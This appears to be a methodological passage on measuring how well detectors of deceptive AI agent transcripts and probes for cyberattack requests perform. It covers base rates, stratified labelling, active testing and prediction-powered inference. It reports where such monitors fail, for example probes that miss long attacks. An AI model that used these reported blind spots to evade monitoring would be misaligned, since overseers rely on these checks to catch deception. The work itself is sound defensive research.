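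A team rarely knows its base rate exactly, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates. In its example, a defence that stops 90 percent of attacks and wrongly intervenes in 0.1 percent of benign interactions has a precision of 47.4 percent when one interaction in a thousand is an attack. The paper also suggests checking only high-value decisions, where attacks are more common.

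The honest transcripts in the test also have to resemble those in the pool. The detector with an AUROC of 0.879 flagged 12 percent of ordinary harmless records and 39 percent of harmless records written to look suspicious. At a base rate of 2 percent, its precision would be 11.7 percent if all the harmless records were ordinary and 3.9 percent if all of them looked suspicious. Matched pairs are useful for finding out what a probe tracks, but they may greatly overstate the false alarm rate in everyday use.

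If the honest examples are representative, a team can use the formula to convert the results of a balanced test to the base rate. It shouldn't throw away deceptive examples to match that rate. When Abbasi and colleagues did that in an earlier version of their study, one confidence interval was about two and a half times as wide as with the formula.

Even so, the balanced test in the table contains only five false alarms. The 95 percent confidence interval for the false alarm rate runs from about 0.3 to 2.3 percent, so the precision in the pool could be from about 17 to 59 percent.

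The team can estimate the false alarm rate much more precisely by running the detector on the whole pool and labelling some of the 1,470 transcripts it flags. If the expert labels 100 of these at random, the estimated number of false alarms will be about 995, with a standard error of 69. This gives a false alarm rate of 1 percent, with a standard error of 0.07 percentage points. If the expert instead labelled 400 random transcripts from the whole pool, the standard error would be 0.5 percentage points.

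### Dividing the pool before sampling

This is a simple case of stratified sampling, in which the team divides the pool into groups, samples each at random and combines the results. Suppose the team wants to estimate how many deceptive transcripts the pool contains. If group h has N_h transcripts and the expert labels m_h of them, the estimate is

D̂ = Σ N_h p̂_h

where p̂_h is the share of deceptive transcripts among the labels from group h. Its variance is

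Σ N_h² σ_h² / m_h

where σ_h = √(p_h(1 − p_h)) is the standard deviation of the labels in the group. (This ignores a small correction for sampling without replacement.)

Labeling one more example in group h reduces the variance of the estimate by roughly N_h²σ_h²/m_h², where N_h is the group's size, σ_h is its standard deviation, and m_h is its number of labels. If this reduction is larger in one group than another, moving labels to that group lowers the overall variance. The best allocation therefore makes the reductions equal across groups, which happens when m_h is proportional to N_h σ_h. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation.

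Suppose a cheap score flags 2,000 transcripts in our pool, which include 300 of the 500 deceptive ones:

| Group | Size | Deceptive | Standard deviation | Size × standard deviation | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 300 | 0.357 | 714 | 56 |
| Not flagged | 98,000 | 200 | 0.045 | 4,423 | 344 |

With this allocation, the standard error of the estimated count is (714 + 4,423)/√400, or about 257. It would be about 353 if we labeled 400 examples chosen at random.

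The unflagged group gets 344 labels, even though only one in 490 of its transcripts is deceptive, because it contributes about six times as much uncertainty to the total as the flagged group. It is 49 times as large, and its standard deviation is only about 8 times smaller. Using 300 labels on the flagged group and 100 on the rest would raise the standard error to 444, which is worse than choosing transcripts at random. A team looking for training examples should instead label mostly flagged transcripts.

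A better score makes the estimate much more precise. If the 2,000 flagged transcripts include 450 of the deceptive ones, the best allocation is about 110 labels for the flagged group and 290 for the rest, and the standard error falls to about 152. Random sampling would need about 2,100 labels to reach that standard error, compared with about 750 to reach the one obtained with the weaker score. Improving the score may therefore be a better use of the team's time than labelling more transcripts.

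The standard error of 257 is still about half the true count of 500, and it doesn't show that the estimate changes in large jumps. Each deceptive transcript the expert finds in the unflagged group adds 285 to the estimate, but the 344 labels from that group will include only 0.7 deceptive transcripts on average, and about half the time they will include none. If the expert finds none, the observed standard deviation in that group is zero, and the team might report a count of about 300 with a standard error of 95. The usual 95 percent interval would then exclude the true count.

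The team also needs the standard deviations before it can allocate the labels. It could estimate them from a first batch, but if that batch contained no deception in the unflagged group, the group's estimated standard deviation would be zero and it would get no more labels. The team should therefore set a minimum number of labels for every group. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant, 2020) describes a method that adjusts the sampling as labels arrive, for tasks where positives can be as rare as one in a million.

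### Active testing of language models

In active testing, an algorithm chooses which test inputs to label. It usually uses a second model, called the surrogate, to predict which labels will be most useful.

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, estimated the average loss of Llama 2 and Gemma 3 models on five classification tasks, including film reviews, financial news and hate speech. Their surrogate was a language model prompted with a few labelled examples, and they didn't update it afterwards. They were more likely to select an input if the surrogate predicted that the tested model would do badly on it, and they used LURE weights to correct for this uneven selection.

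In the main comparison, which covered four of the tasks and up to 400 labels, the median estimation error was 32 percent lower than with random choice. Berrada and colleagues measured squared error, which halves when the number of randomly chosen examples doubles, so this is equivalent to needing about a third fewer labels. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well even for a model ten times its size.

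Active testing failed when a 70-billion-parameter surrogate helped evaluate a model of the same size on film reviews. Of the 45 reviews with the highest loss, 75 percent had the wrong label. The method had been selecting reviews with mistakes in the answer key, and it worked again once the researchers removed the high-loss reviews. They also found a way to estimate the method's error from a single run, which helps teams that can run the test only once. The estimate's 95 percent intervals contained the true error 88 percent of the time.

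In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of the LURE approach on models that write out their answers. Neither version did better than random choice on any of the four benchmarks. The researchers attribute this to the weights, which become very large when the surrogate is confident about an input that the tested model finds difficult. In a stratified sample, every label from the same group has the same weight, so a single unexpected result distorts the estimate less.

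Their method has a smaller model answer each question ten times, then sorts the questions into five groups by how much the answers differ in meaning. It gives each group labels in proportion to

N_h (√(p_h(1 − p_h)) + 0.75)

where p_h is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one. These are the numbers of labels needed for equal accuracy:

| Benchmark | Subject | Random choice | Approximate Neyman | Saving |
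|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | Academic knowledge | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder reasoning | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate science | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench | Questions about images | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

The average saving is 22.9 percent. In a separate comparison on MMLU-Redux, the squared error was 83.7 percent of what random choice gave, and knowing the true standard deviations would have reduced it only to 82.8 percent.

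Neither study tested anything as rare as deception in our pool. The rarest class in Berrada and colleagues' tasks was hate speech, at 11 percent. The constant of 0.75 in Liu and colleagues' formula gives some labels even to groups where the surrogate is confident, but it would outweigh the difference between our two groups. Even with the correct standard deviations of 0.357 and 0.045, the formula would give the flagged group only 11 labels, raising the standard error from 257 to about 311. A team working with rare deception should use a much smaller constant.

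### Correcting machine labels with expert ones

The team could also have a language model label the whole pool, then use the expert's labels to estimate how far off the machine is. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. It gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the machine labeller. Let g be the machine's label for a transcript and y the expert's, each 1 for deceptive and 0 for honest. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimated share of deceptive transcripts in a form equivalent to

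θ̂ = λ · (average of g without expert labels) + (average of y − λg with expert labels)

The first average is over the transcripts only the machine has labelled, and the second is over those the expert has labelled too. If the expert's transcripts are a random sample, any bias in g appears in both terms with opposite signs and cancels on average. The number λ sets how much the estimate relies on the machine's labels, and when λ = 0 the estimate uses only the expert's. *PPI++* (2023) introduced a way to choose λ automatically, so that poor machine labels get little weight.

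The choice of λ matters a lot in our pool. Suppose the machine labels the same 2,000 transcripts as deceptive, but only 300 of them are. With λ = 1 and 400 random expert labels, the standard error of the count is about 685, almost twice what it would be without the machine, because the machine's 1,700 false alarms add noise. The best λ, about 0.15, lowers the standard error to 337.

A stratified sample with labels in proportion to group size would also have a standard error of 337, because it uses the same information about which transcripts the machine flagged. Neyman allocation reduces the standard error to 257 because it also changes which transcripts the expert sees. When a machine's yes-or-no labels are available before the expert starts, the team should therefore use them both to choose the sample and to correct the estimate.

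Prediction-powered inference is more useful when the expert has already labelled a random sample, or when the team wants to estimate something more complicated than a count. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026) extended it to detection rates, false alarm rates and the AUROC in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*. They proved that, with a suitable weight, the variance is never greater than with the expert labels alone. They also give versions for when the labelled and unlabelled examples come from different distributions.

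But the proof applies to large samples, and a random 400 from our pool would contain about two deceptive transcripts. A team also can't save labels by treating the machine's answers as correct. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that this leads researchers to plan for too few expert labels. In our example, it would also give a count of 2,000 with no apparent uncertainty.

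### When the expert finds no deception

If the expert labels 400 random transcripts and finds no deception, the team still can't conclude that the pool contains none. With a base rate of p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰, which equals 5 percent when p is about 0.75 percent. The team can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the pool contains fewer than about 750 deceptive transcripts. Our pool contains 500, and it still has a 13 percent chance of producing this result. As a rule of thumb, when n random labels include no positives, the 95 percent upper limit on the base rate is about 3/n.

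The same limit makes detection rates much harder to measure than false alarm rates. The detector with a 95 percent detection rate misses 25 deceptive transcripts, which are among the 98,530 it doesn't flag. If the expert labels 300 unflagged transcripts at random and finds them all honest, there could still be about 980 deceptive ones among the 98,530. The detector's true detection rate could then be as low as 33 percent. To show that it is at least 90 percent, the expert would have to label about 5,600 unflagged transcripts and find no deception.

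The expert may also become less reliable during such a long run of honest transcripts. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) explains that people tend to answer "negative" more often when positives are rare, and so miss more of them. The team could mix known deceptive transcripts into the queue and count how many the expert misses.

Test sets with known labels avoid some of these problems, because researchers can include as many deceptive examples as they like. The results then depend on how closely those examples resemble the deception the detector will be used to find.

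### Test sets that differ from the training data

Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors on one collection of agent records and tested them on another, where their AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. One of these methods reached 0.996 when trained and tested on the second collection, apparently because it had learned to recognise the fixed wording of the attacks there. More test labels from either collection would only have measured its performance on that collection more precisely.

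*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of change in its tests. The researchers' probes read Gemini's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They tested the probes on four sets of harmless prompts and five of attacks, all different from the training and validation data. For example, they trained on ordinary prompts from one Google product and tested on prompts from another. They chose each probe's threshold using non-coding prompts as the ordinary traffic, then tested it on coding prompts. They used very long prompts (the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens) only for testing, except that they trained one probe on them for comparison.

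These are the results for four of the probes:

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Probe that takes the highest average over short stretches of text | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe that uses only the highest-scoring tokens when tested | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |

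All four probes look about equally good on short attacks. The first misses most of the long attacks, which makes its record of no false alarms on 812 long harmless prompts less impressive. The last flags nearly half of the long harmless prompts. A test needs both long attacks and long harmless prompts to expose both failures.

Kramár and colleagues chose the thresholds by minimising a weighted average of the error rates. The false alarm rate on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as the miss rate, because real attacks are very rare. The false alarm rate on harmless questions about cybersecurity counted 0.4 times as much as the miss rate. These weights depend on a judgement about how bad each kind of error is, and a team with different priorities might prefer a different probe, so it helps to report each error rate separately.

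A team testing a deception detector could vary conversation length, task type and the kind of lie in the same way. It probably couldn't pay experts to label a separate sample for every combination. But Kramár and colleagues made their long attacks by inserting known short ones into large amounts of code, and the team could similarly insert known lies into long agent logs. The results would show whether length alone makes the detector fail, though an inserted lie may be easier or harder to detect than one the model originally told in that log.
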